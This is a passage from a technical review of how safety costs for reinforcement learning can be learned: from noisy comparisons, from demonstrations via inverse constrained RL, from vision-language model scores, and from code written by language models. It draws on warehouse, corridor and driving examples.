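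Much the same objection applies to $\delta$. On Goal, the true cost was 28.1 with no dead zone, and 27.5, 18.5 and 16.5 with widths of 0.1, 1 and 2. Li and colleagues could identify 1 as the best setting only because they had the true cost for comparison. The later adjustment from new labels helps and seems to be necessary, since without those labels PbCRL exceeded the budget on both Goal and Push, with costs of 22.7 and 37.5. The first 18,000 of the 20,000 comparisons also used trajectories from an agent trained on the true cost, which designers wouldn't have in practice.

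Whatever the choice of $\delta$, a model also can't learn from rankings and labels alone how much worse a crushed leg is than a bruise. It needs some information about magnitude. If the worst of the ten shifts had cost 1,500 instead of 150, the rankings and labels would have been the same. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone makes the upper tail of the learned costs heavier, but they don't prove that the tail has the right weight.

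### How much noise the comparisons can take

The robot experiments used answers computed from the true cost, and Li and colleagues list the assumption of noise-free feedback as a limitation. They ran one test that included wrong answers, and measured the distance between the learned and true cost distributions, where smaller is better.

| Wrong answers on Goal | PbCRL | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
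| None | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5 per cent | 24.5 | 53.4 |
| 10 per cent | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| 30 per cent | 82.8 | 79.6 |

At 30 per cent noise, PbCRL no longer has an advantage. In a driving task with a blocked road, the two methods were about equally accurate at every noise level from 0 to 10 per cent, so the dead zone may matter less in that task.

Agreement between annotators in the Safe RLHF project gives a rough idea of how noisy real answers are. If each annotator picks the wrong response independently with probability $e$, two of them agree with probability $1 - 2e(1-e)$. The project's agreement rate of 66.53 per cent then implies an error rate of about 21 per cent, between the last two rows of the table. An error rate of 5 per cent therefore looks optimistic, although judging text is different from judging a robot's route, and people probably make most of their mistakes on close calls rather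 than at random.

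## What can demonstrations of safe behaviour reveal about catastrophic states?

Unlike labels and comparisons, demonstrations don't need somebody to judge harm, only somebody who already avoids it. Experienced forklift drivers may never have written down where it is dangerous to drive, but their routes contain that information. If they want to deliver pallets quickly but all go round the packing area when the direct route runs through it, something in that area is probably off limits. Researchers call this reasoning constraint inference, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

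Inferring constraints from demonstrations depends on knowing the demonstrators' reward, because a detour is evidence of a constraint only if the direct route would have earned more reward.

### From detours to constraints

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a statistical problem. They assume that demonstrators usually choose good routes but sometimes choose worse ones. If $U$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ that avoids $U$ is

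$$P(\tau \mid U) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(U)}, \qquad Z(U) = \sum_{\tau' \text{ avoids } U} e^{\beta R(\tau')},$$

and any other trajectory has a probability of zero. $R(\tau)$ is the total reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best option. A constraint that rules out even one demonstration therefore has a likelihood of zero. Among the others, the best is the one with the smallest $Z(U)$, because it rules out the most attractive trajectories that nobody took.

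Suppose a forklift driver can go through the packing area for a reward of 3, along the main aisle for 2 or along the outer aisle for 1, with $\beta = 1$. Ten drivers all take the main aisle.

| What is forbidden | Chance that one driver takes the main aisle | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 per cent | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Outer aisle | 27 per cent | 1 in 500,000 |
| Packing area | 73 per cent | 1 in 23 |
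| Both | 100 per cent | Certain |

A ban on the packing area explains most of the behaviour. Adding a ban on the outer aisle makes the fit perfect, but there is little evidence for this second ban, since drivers would rarely choose that aisle even if it were allowed.

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one constraint at a time. At each step it picks the state, action or feature that rules out the most remaining probability without ruling out a demonstration, and it stops when another constraint would barely improve the fit. The constraints chosen this way always rule out at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

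They tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on one diagonal move, which led away from the goal, so demonstrators would rarely have made it anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the fit was excellent, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

They also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three that were free.

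Many later methods start from the same model of noisy choice. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents it as a way to choose among the many rewards that fit the same behaviour.

### Learning the constraint with a neural network

It is impossible to enumerate every state when positions and speeds are continuous. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a neural network to estimate how permissible each state-action pair is. Its output $\phi(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the cost is $\hat c = 1 - \phi$.

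Training alternates between a policy and the network. The policy first learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current cost. The network then changes in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This raises $\phi$ where the demonstrators go and lowers it where only the policy goes. In the warehouse, the first policy would cut through the packing area, so the cost there would rise. The next policy might try a different shortcut, and this would repeat until the policy drove like the human drivers. An extra term pushes $\phi$ towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

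Anwar and colleagues tested this on two simulated walking robots that could earn more reward by moving backwards into an off-limits region. The robots learned to stay out and earned about as much reward as the demonstrators. A variant of a standard imitation method did equally well.

The two methods gave different results when the researchers reused the constraints learned on the four-legged robot for a simple point-shaped robot and a four-legged one with two disabled legs. With Anwar and colleagues' constraint, both robots reached the demonstrators' level. With the imitation method's constraint, they broke no rules but earned less reward than robots with no constraint, apparently because it forbade too much. Reproducing the demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a learned cost is correct in other settings.

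### Allowing for a budget

Both methods described so far infer hard constraints, which have a budget of zero. This makes them sensitive to mistakes by the demonstrators. If one driver out of a hundred cuts through the packing area, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can no longer forbid entering that area.

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, instead infer a cost that the demonstrators keep within a budget on average. The method alternates between two problems:

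$$\pi \leftarrow \arg\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') \;\text{ subject to }\; J_{\hat c}(\pi') \le d,$$

$$\hat c \leftarrow \arg\max_{c'} \min_{\pi' \in \Pi} J_{c'}(\pi') \;\text{ subject to }\; J_{c'}(\pi_E) \le d.$$

$\Pi$ contains all the policies found so far, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrators' policy. The first line finds the best policy within the budget. The second raises the lowest cost of any policy in $\Pi$ while keeping the demonstrators within the budget. A policy that earns more reward than the demonstrators eventually exceeds the budget, and the search moves to another policy.

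The researchers choose $d$ in advance, which loses no generality because the learned cost can scale to match it. But the learned cost then has no natural unit, so a cost of 10 for entering the packing area doesn't mean that entering it is ten times as damaging as something with a cost of 1.

Gaurav and colleagues proved that the procedure ends with a policy that behaves like the demonstrators', provided that no other policy earns the same reward. The learned cost can still differ from the true one, because the theorem covers only behaviour. The practical algorithm replaces the minimum over policies with a weighted average, which is easier to compute, but the guarantee no longer holds.

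In tests on two small grids and two versions of the pole-balancing task, the method's mean squared error against the true constraint was between 0.02 and 0.08. Anwar and colleagues' method had errors between 0.11 and 0.27 on the same tasks, although Gaurav and colleagues note that it might have needed more careful tuning. A little randomness in the environment improved the learned constraint, but too much made it worse.

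### Constructing the unsafe trajectories

Safe demonstrations can also yield unsafe examples without putting anyone at risk. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), the demonstrator tries to minimise a known quantity, such as path length. Any shorter path with the same start and goal that the robot could physically follow must break an unknown rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

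The algorithm samples many such shorter paths and divides the space into cells. It then looks for a map in which every cell on a demonstrated path is safe and every shorter path contains at least one unsafe cell. A shorter path that crosses many cells gives little information, because any of them could be the unsafe one. The algorithm therefore also samples shorter paths that differ from a demonstration in only a small part. If only one point differs, that point must be unsafe.

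Chou and colleagues counted how many maps remained possible on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations there were $2^{25}$, or about 34 million.

| Demonstrations | Maps consistent with the safe paths | Maps consistent with the safe and constructed unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three maps differ in two cells. No shorter path crosses only one of those cells, so more demonstrations of this kind can't show which map is right.

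The method can also identify with certainty only the part of a forbidden region that lies within one step of its edge. If a robot moves at most 10 centimetres per step, that is the outermost 10 centimetres. Any path to the middle must cross this strip, so the strip alone is enough to explain why the demonstrators stayed out. Knowing only the strip would keep a forklift out of the packing area, but it wouldn't stop an overhead crane from lowering a load into the middle. The method can miss parts of the edge too. A driver who goes straight along a wall is already on the shortest path, so that part of the route gives no evidence of the wall.

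Human drivers rarely take the exact shortest path, so a shorter path is not necessarily unsafe. In a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe if its cost was below 90 per cent of the human driver's. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the assumed probability that the path was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The learned map was recognisable, but its error was higher than in any of their other experiments.

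### How well the methods do

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on five simulated robots and a highway driving task built from recordings of real traffic. The robots had to stay out of a certain region, and the car had to keep below 40 metres per second or at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true constraint, because nobody knows exactly which rules human drivers follow.

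The table shows the percentage of test runs in which the trained policy broke the true constraint. The maximum-likelihood method comes from Anwar and colleagues. The last method learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint.

| Task | Adversarial imitation | Simple classifier | Maximum likelihood | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
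| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

No method is best in every case. Adversarial imitation often has the fewest violations, but on the highway speed task it earned a reward of about −19, while the others earned between −1 and 1. Policies on the highway had violation rates of 14 to 41 per cent, even though the demonstrations they learned from contained no violations. Those rates would be unacceptable if the constraint marked real catastrophes.

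Liu and colleagues also tested demonstrations in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories broke the constraint. As that share rose, the trained policies broke the constraint more often. The maximum-likelihood method was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80 per cent. A designer would have trouble noticing this, because measuring the share of violations requires knowing the true constraint.

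Safe but inefficient demonstrations cause a different error. Gaurav and colleagues expect their method to learn spurious constraints under which the inefficient behaviour is optimal. If forklift drivers take a longer route because it passes the coffee machine, the method might assign a cost to the direct route.

### Why the answer is not unique

In the ten-driver example, the best-fitting constraint forbade both routes that nobody took. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of states and actions can be a constraint, the best fit always forbids everything absent from the demonstrations. A robot trained on that cost function could only copy the drivers. Researchers therefore look for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour, which reduces false alarms but makes missed catastrophes more likely.

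Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole set of costs that fit. With a hard constraint, an action gets a cost if the demonstrators never take it and it would earn more than their own choice:

$$\hat c(s,a) = \zeta(s,a)\, A_r(s,a).$$

$A_r(s,a)$ is the advantage, meaning the extra reward from taking the action once and then continuing as the demonstrators do. The positive factor $\zeta$ is arbitrary, so we can't learn from demonstrations how severe a harm is. If an action the demonstrators never take has no advantage, the smallest constraint gives it no cost.

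Suppose the warehouse has an open pit behind its charging dock, where nobody delivers anything. Drivers never go there, but they would have no reason to go there even if the pit were ordinary floor, so the pit gets a cost of zero. If the company later adds a delivery point on the far side, the shortest route might lead into the pit, and the learned cost would not penalise that route. The cost can thus be adequate for the original task and fail when the reward changes.

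Yue and colleagues take the reward as known, but their formula implies that an error in the assumed reward also becomes an error in the cost. For example, drivers might avoid an aisle because its rough floor drains the battery. If the assumed reward counts only time, the aisle appears to have a positive advantage, and the model marks a harmless place as forbidden. The opposite error is more dangerous. If drivers avoid a fast aisle because people walk there, but the assumed reward wrongly treats the aisle as slow, that reward already explains their detour and the model assigns the aisle no cost.

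Learning the reward and the constraint together doesn't remove the problem, because either a low reward for the aisle or a ban on using it can explain the same behaviour. Demonstrations of more varied tasks help. If drivers avoid an aisle both when they are in a hurry and when they are saving battery, a constraint becomes the more likely explanation.

### How many observations it takes

Yue and colleagues also calculated how much data is sufficient to estimate the set of possible costs. Their learner explores the environment and observes what the expert would do in each state it visits. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a tolerated error of $\varepsilon$ in the predicted total cost, it needs at most about

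$$n \approx \frac{\sigma^2 S A}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$$

observations, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many. The quantity $\sigma$ grows when the smallest nonzero advantage shrinks, so a rule that is barely worth breaking is the hardest to detect. It also depends on the discount factor. Moving $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99, with everything else unchanged, multiplies the bound by about a million. This is an upper bound, and a real problem may need far fewer observations.

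A second algorithm explores only with policies that could still be optimal, and its bound is never worse than the first's. In four small grid worlds, it learned faster than five other ways of exploring. In two of those worlds, the learned constraints didn't fully match the true ones, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route. Even perfect estimates would determine only the set of costs that fit the expert's behaviour, not which of them is true.

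The second algorithm searches for places where the reward is higher than the expert's, since hidden constraints are most likely to be there. This exploration is better suited to a simulator than to a real warehouse.

Designers who have only a fixed set of recordings need other methods. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers several methods for demonstrations that show only part of the environment. Some keep a distribution over constraints, some generate additional data, and some work entirely from recordings. One also uses people's preferences.

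### When failure is already inevitable

Even with perfect demonstrations and a known reward, the learned constraint may mark all states from which failure can no longer be avoided, rather than only those in which it has already happened. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two sets. The first includes the second, and control engineers call it the backward reachable tube.

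Demonstrations alone can't show whether an expert was told to avoid only failures or every state from which failure is inevitable. For example, a forklift driver who never hits a wall also never gets into a state where the forklift can't stop before hitting it. Qadri and colleagues proved that the two instructions lead to exactly the same best policies.

They then worked out which set an ideal learner would find. Let $\rho_0(s)$ be how often an unconstrained policy visits state $s$, and $\rho_E(s)$ how often the demonstrators do. The best classifier for telling the two apart gives the state a cost of

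$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

The cost is infinite in states that the unconstrained policy visits but the demonstrators never do. The proof assumes that the demonstrators at least occasionally visit every state from which they could still avoid failure. Under this assumption, the states with infinite cost are exactly those from which failure is inevitable.

Real demonstrators don't visit every safe state, but recordings of many different tasks cover more of them. Qadri and colleagues used about 200 tasks in a simulation of a small car that had to get round a circular obstacle. One version of the car could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other was sluggish. For both versions, the learned constraint resembled a separately computed set of inevitable failures. For the agile car, that set was hardly larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that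 the difference between the obstacle and the set of inevitable failures had attracted little attention because earlier experiments often used agile robots. The remaining errors came partly from gaps in the demonstrations, and adding tasks took a lot of computation because each one required training another policy.

### A corridor with a cliff

The learned constraint depends on what the demonstrator's vehicle can do. Suppose a corridor ends at the edge of a loading dock, with a drop on the other side. A robot is $x$ metres from the edge, moving towards it at $v$ metres per second, and can brake at $b$ metres per second squared. It will go over the edge if

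$$\frac{v^2}{2b} > x.$$

The demonstrator's robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, like the warehouse robot, so it also needs 2.25 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. With ideal demonstrations, the learned constraint forbids being closer than 2.25 metres at that speed. The designers then use the same constraint for two other robots.

| Robot | Braking | Stopping distance at 3 metres per second | Error in the learned constraint |
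|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's | 2 | 2.25 m | None |
| Better brakes | 4 | 1.125 m | False alarms between 1.125 and 2.25 m |
| Worse brakes | 1 | 4.5 m | Missed catastrophes between 2.25 and 4.5 m |

The constraint is too strict for the robot with better brakes. One metre from the edge, the robot could safely travel at 2.8 metres per second, but the constraint limits it to 2. The robot may lose a lot of reward as a result if it often works near the edge.

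For the robot with worse brakes, the constraint is too loose to use as a label or an alarm. When the robot is 3 metres from the edge and moving towards it at 3 metres per second, it is certain to fall, but the learned cost is zero. If an alarm triggers full braking at 2.25 metres, the robot still goes over the edge at about 2.1 metres per second.

A planner that looks ahead can use the same constraint safely. The forbidden set still includes the edge, so any path that stays out of the set also avoids the fall. With an accurate model of its brakes, the robot would find that it has to start slowing down at 4.5 metres to stay out. Qadri and colleagues argue that such a robot would be overly cautious, but this doesn't seem to follow when the demonstrator's set of inevitable failures lies entirely inside the robot's own, as it does in the corridor. Any path that keeps the robot safe forever never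 enters the robot's set, so it can't enter the demonstrator's smaller set either, and the constraint doesn't rule it out.

### When the larger set is useful

Qadri and colleagues describe both benefits and drawbacks to learning the larger set. Many safety controllers require the set of states from which failure is inevitable, and calculating it normally requires a list of the failures. Demonstrations can provide an estimate without that list. The larger set can also speed up training, because the algorithm has fewer policies to consider. In the warehouse, using the larger set would correct part of the timing error in a cost that appears only on contact.

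These benefits depend on the new robot moving much like the demonstrator's robot. Anwar and colleagues transferred a constraint between robots with different bodies, but the constraint depended only on the robot's position, and the forbidden region was the same for every robot. A constraint based only on position can't represent a stopping distance that changes with speed. Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on how the robot moves.

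They also suggest collecting demonstrations from several vehicles, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids, but they haven't tested this. In the corridor, combining demonstrators that brake at 1, 2 and 4 metres per second squared would reduce the forbidden distance at 3 metres per second from 4.5 metres to 1.125. The result is closer to the actual edge, but it still depends on the best brakes in the group. Designers would then have to recalculate the safe distance for each new robot, because the combined constraint would leave most of them too little room to stop.

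## Can a pretrained vision-language model supply the cost?

Designers who learn a cost from labels, comparisons or demonstrations have to collect them again for each new kind of harm. A pretrained vision-language model might save them the work. It has learned from a huge number of captioned images which pictures go with which words, so it already contains some information about what a crash looks like. The designers would only have to write a sentence such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and use the model to measure how well each camera image matches it.

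Much of the evidence on whether a pretrained vision-language model can supply the cost comes from three papers that Tetteh and Fleming published between June and October 2026. The June paper reported early warning of collisions, but the later two refuted most of that claim.

### From a sentence to a score

The papers mainly use CLIP, which converts images and sentences into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. The match between an image and a sentence is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way. CLIP is frozen, meaning that training never changes it.

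Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$ and $t_i$ the embedding of caption $i$, both scaled to length 1. With four captions about safe driving and four about danger, the two scores and their margin are

$$s_+ = \tfrac14 \sum_{i \in \text{safe}} f(x)\cdot t_i, \qquad s_- = \tfrac14 \sum_{i \in \text{danger}} f(x)\cdot t_i, \qquad m = s_+ - s_-.$$

A further formula turns the margin into a confidence between 0 and 1:

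$$\kappa = |\,2\sigma(100\,m) - 1\,|.$$

If an image scores 0.27 for safety and 0.25 for danger, $m$ is 0.02 and $\kappa$ is 0.76. Because of the absolute value, $\kappa$ is also 0.76 if the danger captions match better by the same amount. $\kappa$ measures how clearly the image matches one group of captions better than the other, regardless of which group it is.

The scores can enter training in three places:

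- **The reward.** The system gets a bonus at each step, equal to $0.1 \times \kappa \times (s_+ + 1)/2$.
- **The cost.** The danger score, rescaled to $(s_- + 1)/2$, is an extra term in $\hat c$.
- **The multiplier.** The average danger score over a batch of episodes, $\bar s$, helps to set the price of cost: $\lambda \leftarrow [\lambda + \eta_1(\text{measured cost} - d) + \eta_2(\bar s - 0.5)]_+$.

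A vision-language model's raw similarity score makes a poor cost because it is never close to zero. On the FormulaOne racetrack, the rescaled danger score averaged about 0.62, which would add more than 600 to the cost of a 1,000-step episode with a budget of 25. Tetteh and Fleming (June 2026) reported in *Seeing Before Colliding* that using the score as a cost did worse than using no image model. With one constrained algorithm on the hardest track, it raised the catastrophe rate from 13 to 20 per cent. They preferred to use the safe score in the reward and the danger score in the multiplier.

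### Early warning in June, none in September

The June paper's evidence for early warning was mainly one plotted episode, in which the danger score rose several steps before the car hit a barrier. Tetteh and Fleming argued that a multiplier given this score would rise before collisions accumulated. They also reported that, on the hardest track, only their full method combined a substantial reward (31.8) with a cost within the budget in most training runs.

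Almost all of that reward was the training bonus that had inflated the logs. Without the confidence weighting, a safe score of 0.27 gives a bonus of about 0.064 per step, or 64 per episode, even if the car is parked. Versions of the method without the weighting logged rewards of about 64. In September, Tetteh and Fleming evaluated the full method without the bonus, and its reward was 0.06.

They also tested for early warning across 360 episodes. For each score, they calculated the probability that a frame shortly before a contact scores higher than a frame with no contact coming, which is 0.5 for a useless score and nearly 1 for a good warning. All 96 results, covering four signals and warning periods of 1 to 40 steps, lay between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores tended to be lower before contact. The confidence $\kappa$ did distinguish frames with a contact already in progress, with results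 of 0.78 and 0.82 on two tracks. The June paper called this a held-out validation, but the September study describes it as fitted and tested on the same frames.

The multiplier term had almost no effect. With $\eta_2 = 0.01$ and an average score of 0.624, it adds 0.00124 to the update, while the gap between measured cost and budget was typically about 15. When Tetteh and Fleming removed the term from the logged updates of 189 runs and replayed them, $\lambda$ changed by at most 0.00036.

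A larger $\eta_2$ would not fix this, because averaging destroys the timing. A score that rises one second before every collision can have the same average as one that rises one second after. The October audit adds a proof of what is left. Suppose the average score is always $\alpha$ times the average cost plus $\beta$. Adding the score to the cost with weight $b$ is then equivalent to keeping the original cost and changing the budget to

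$$\frac{d - b\beta}{1 + b\alpha}.$$

With $d = 25$, $b = 10$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the new budget is about 18.2. The designers could have set that budget directly, without the image model. Nobody has checked whether real scores satisfy the assumption.

The effect on catastrophes also changed between the two papers. The table gives the percentage catastrophe rate without and with the method, in MetaDrive and in a simpler task where a car must reach a goal.

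| Setting | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 30 → 35 | 14.0 → 32.7 |
| MetaDrive, medium | 41 → 26 | 26.0 → 28.0 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 33 → 31 | 31.6 → 19.4 |
| Car reaching a goal | 7.5 → 5.0 | 13.2 → 12.7 |

In June the method helped on the medium setting, and the paper attributed this to merging traffic, which gives the model several steps of warning. In September the method helped on the hard setting instead. The June explanation also assumed a front-facing camera, but the October audit describes MetaDrive's images as top-down.

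The improvement on the hard setting is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Nine of the ten training runs had fewer catastrophes with the method, and the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. But two sets of runs with identical settings differed by 8.2 points. Some cars may have avoided collisions by driving less. With the method, 28.6 per cent of episodes had zero cost and a reward below 20, compared with 5.2 per cent without it. The increase in catastrophes on the easy setting is based on only three training runs per method, all of which got worse. Its cause is unknown.

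### What the score responds to

For the October audit, Tetteh and Fleming recorded policies trained without any image model and scored the recordings afterwards, so the score could not have influenced what the cars did. In 180 racetrack episodes from three policies, they found 130 contacts that followed at least 20 contact-free steps. They compared the moments before each contact with contact-free moments from the same episode.

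The confidence $\kappa$ fell about 20 steps (0.8 seconds) before contact and stayed low without falling further as the barrier approached. The average drop was 0.16. It was still between 0.13 and 0.15 when each moment was matched to contact-free moments with a similar distance and direction to the nearest barrier, or a similar time to impact, so it does not simply reflect barriers being closer before a crash. The confidence therefore contains some information about coming contacts, but it falls before them, whereas a danger alarm would rise.

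One possible cause of the drop is that the model detects the barrier. Another is that all eight captions describe a racing car on a track, and a car about to crash has often turned so that the image no longer matches that description. The drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest barrier was far away and 0.34, possibly zero, when it was near, whereas barrier detection should produce the largest drop near a barrier. Tetteh and Fleming did not formally test the difference between these two drops.

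Rewriting the captions gave clearer evidence. Each row below uses the same images and shows how their match with a set of four captions changed before contact, in standard deviations.

| Captions | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe captions | "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 |
| Their opposites | "the racecar is not centered on the track and is not driving safely" | −0.51 |
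| Absurd | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 (may be zero) |
| Original danger captions | "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" | −0.23 (may be zero) |
| Unrelated | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 |

Captions that contradict each other gave almost identical results. The match improved only for unrelated captions, as one would expect if the image were drifting away from the racetrack scene.

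Each caption's embedding is the average of all eight, $\bar t$, plus a part of its own. A further test scored images using $\bar t$ alone. This score doesn't distinguish safe from dangerous, but its drop was still 73 per cent as large as the margin's. So before contact, the image's embedding moves away from the scene the captions have in common, by an amount comparable to the change in the supposed safety signal. This doesn't mean that $\bar t$ accounts for 73 per cent of the margin's drop, because the margin subtracts four captions from four others, which cancels $\bar t$.

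The division into safe and dangerous captions matters somewhat. Of the 70 ways to split the eight captions into two groups of four, the real one had the third-largest effect, about five times the average, behind two splits that mixed safe and dangerous captions. But in one comparison the density of edges in the image, which involves no language, fell about 60 per cent as much as the margin did, and the difference between the two falls could be due to chance.

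The camera position also mattered. Tetteh and Fleming rendered each moment from four viewpoints, keeping the car's movements identical. On the racetrack, only the driver's view showed a clear drop. Three of the four views showed one in one Safety-Gymnasium task, but only the two overhead views did in another. MetaDrive's top-down images showed none across 416 contacts. Tetteh and Fleming suspected that the overhead views worked better where hazards were flat discs on the floor, almost invisible from the robot's height, but making the discs taller did not noticeably shift the advantage towards the robot's view. There is no rule for choosing the camera in advance, and a score that works in one warehouse might stop working if someone moves the camera.

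### Fewer catastrophes with a constant

Tetteh and Fleming also used the audit to investigate why the method had reduced catastrophes on MetaDrive's hard setting. They trained new policies with the reward bonus and varied only the confidence $\kappa$.

| Confidence used in the bonus | Training runs | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No image model or bonus | 10 | 28.1 per cent |
| Calculated from the current image | 10 | 19.2 per cent |
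| Fixed at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6 per cent |
| Copied from a different episode | 15 | 21.0 per cent |

A constant did as well as the real signal, though the experiment is too small to prove the two equivalent. The improvement over using no image model ($p = 0.036$) is also smaller than the experiment could reliably detect. Still, a designer who saw only the first two rows would have concluded that the model was recognising danger.

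Fixing $\kappa$ may not remove the image from training, because the bonus in the September formula also contains the safe score $s_+$, which changes from frame to frame unless the experimenters freeze it too. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the confidence signal than against using images at all. It also concerns only the reward route, so it can't show how a good image-based score would perform as a cost at each step.

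### Larger models and trained ones

Most of these tests used CLIP's small ViT-B/32 version, in which the average similarity between a safe and a dangerous caption was 0.883, the same as between two safe captions. The two groups were therefore barely distinguishable even as text. A larger version, ViT-L/14, separated them better, and its danger score rose by 0.84 standard deviations before contact. The danger score also rose in Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about an image, but less consistently. Replacing the eight captions with two simple labels, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision", made the danger score rise even in the small version.

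These increases might reflect real recognition of hazards, but Tetteh and Fleming can't tell because they ran the caption rewrites and the barrier-distance test only on the small version. In the June paper, training with Qwen2-VL-7B instead of CLIP did not reduce the cost. All three models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The audit is good evidence against using a small frozen model this way, but it provides little evidence about a stronger model or one fine-tuned on the task.

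Other systems train the part that recognises danger, which requires a source of correct costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) starts from written rules, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass". Crowdworkers wrote more than 3,000 of these rules for a grid world and a simulated robot.

In the grid world, a random policy first explores while the environment supplies the true costs. An interpreter learns from these data to convert a rule and an observation into a map of forbidden cells. It also extracts the budget from the text, such as a limit of five steps on lava. The interpreter then replaces the true cost while the policy trains. Yang and colleagues tested it on rules with new wording and on tasks with new rewards. It generally led to fewer violations than methods that fed the text straight into the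 policy. But the hazards were of the same kinds as in training (lava, water and grass), and the interpreter had no examples from which to learn about others, such as fire exits.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a risk predictor inside a world model for robot arms. The arms are controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. The world model generates video of what would happen if the arm carried out a proposed movement, and a small network then estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. This network was trained on 1,500 simulated trajectories with collision labels, half of which contained a collision.

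Unlike a caption score, this predictor takes the proposed action into account. A warehouse robot two metres from a worker may look the same whether it is about to brake or accelerate, but only accelerating is dangerous. On held-out data, the predictor rated a contact step as riskier than a safe one 91 to 97 per cent of the time. The full system completed 53.25 per cent of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00 per cent for the best alternative. When the obstacles were in positions it had not trained on, its lead shrank to 49.62 per cent against 49.50. On one task, removing the risk predictor cut safe completions from 48 to 38 per cent.

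*SafeDojo* turns the predictor's output into a cost by averaging its values over the 16 riskiest steps, with a budget of 0.2. A trajectory with three steps of certain contact and no risk elsewhere has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within budget. The paper acknowledges that meeting this budget does not show that the real constraint holds. Its collision labels also contain no information about force.

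### Letting a language model write the code

A language model can also write the cost function once, as a program that designers can read and test before training, instead of scoring every image. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a small step in this direction. A language model extracts the objects from a plain instruction, such as one not to bump into any plants, and a monitor penalises the system whenever it breaks the rule.

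In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) have the language model write the whole cost function. Their recordings contain almost no accidents, so an ordinary classifier would have too few to learn from. They give the model the safety rule, a description of the sensor readings and an instruction to be slightly stricter than the rule. They then test the function, which must flag all of up to 100 known unsafe examples and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe recordings. If the function fails either test, the model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.

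In one task, the rule required a robot to stay 0.3 metres from hazards and not touch pillars. The first program flagged only 2 per cent of the safe recordings. The second extended the distances to 0.60 metres for hazards and 0.75 metres for pillars, and flagged 40 per cent. The researchers accepted the third, which used 0.45 and 0.60 metres.

For a walking robot with a speed limit of 2.3415, a program with a 5 per cent safety margin missed two of the 100 unsafe examples. These violations revealed a measurement problem that the written rule did not mention. The robot's sensors recorded its speed only at the end of each step, and it could have been faster in between. A margin of 10 per cent still missed one example, so the model raised it to 15 per cent.

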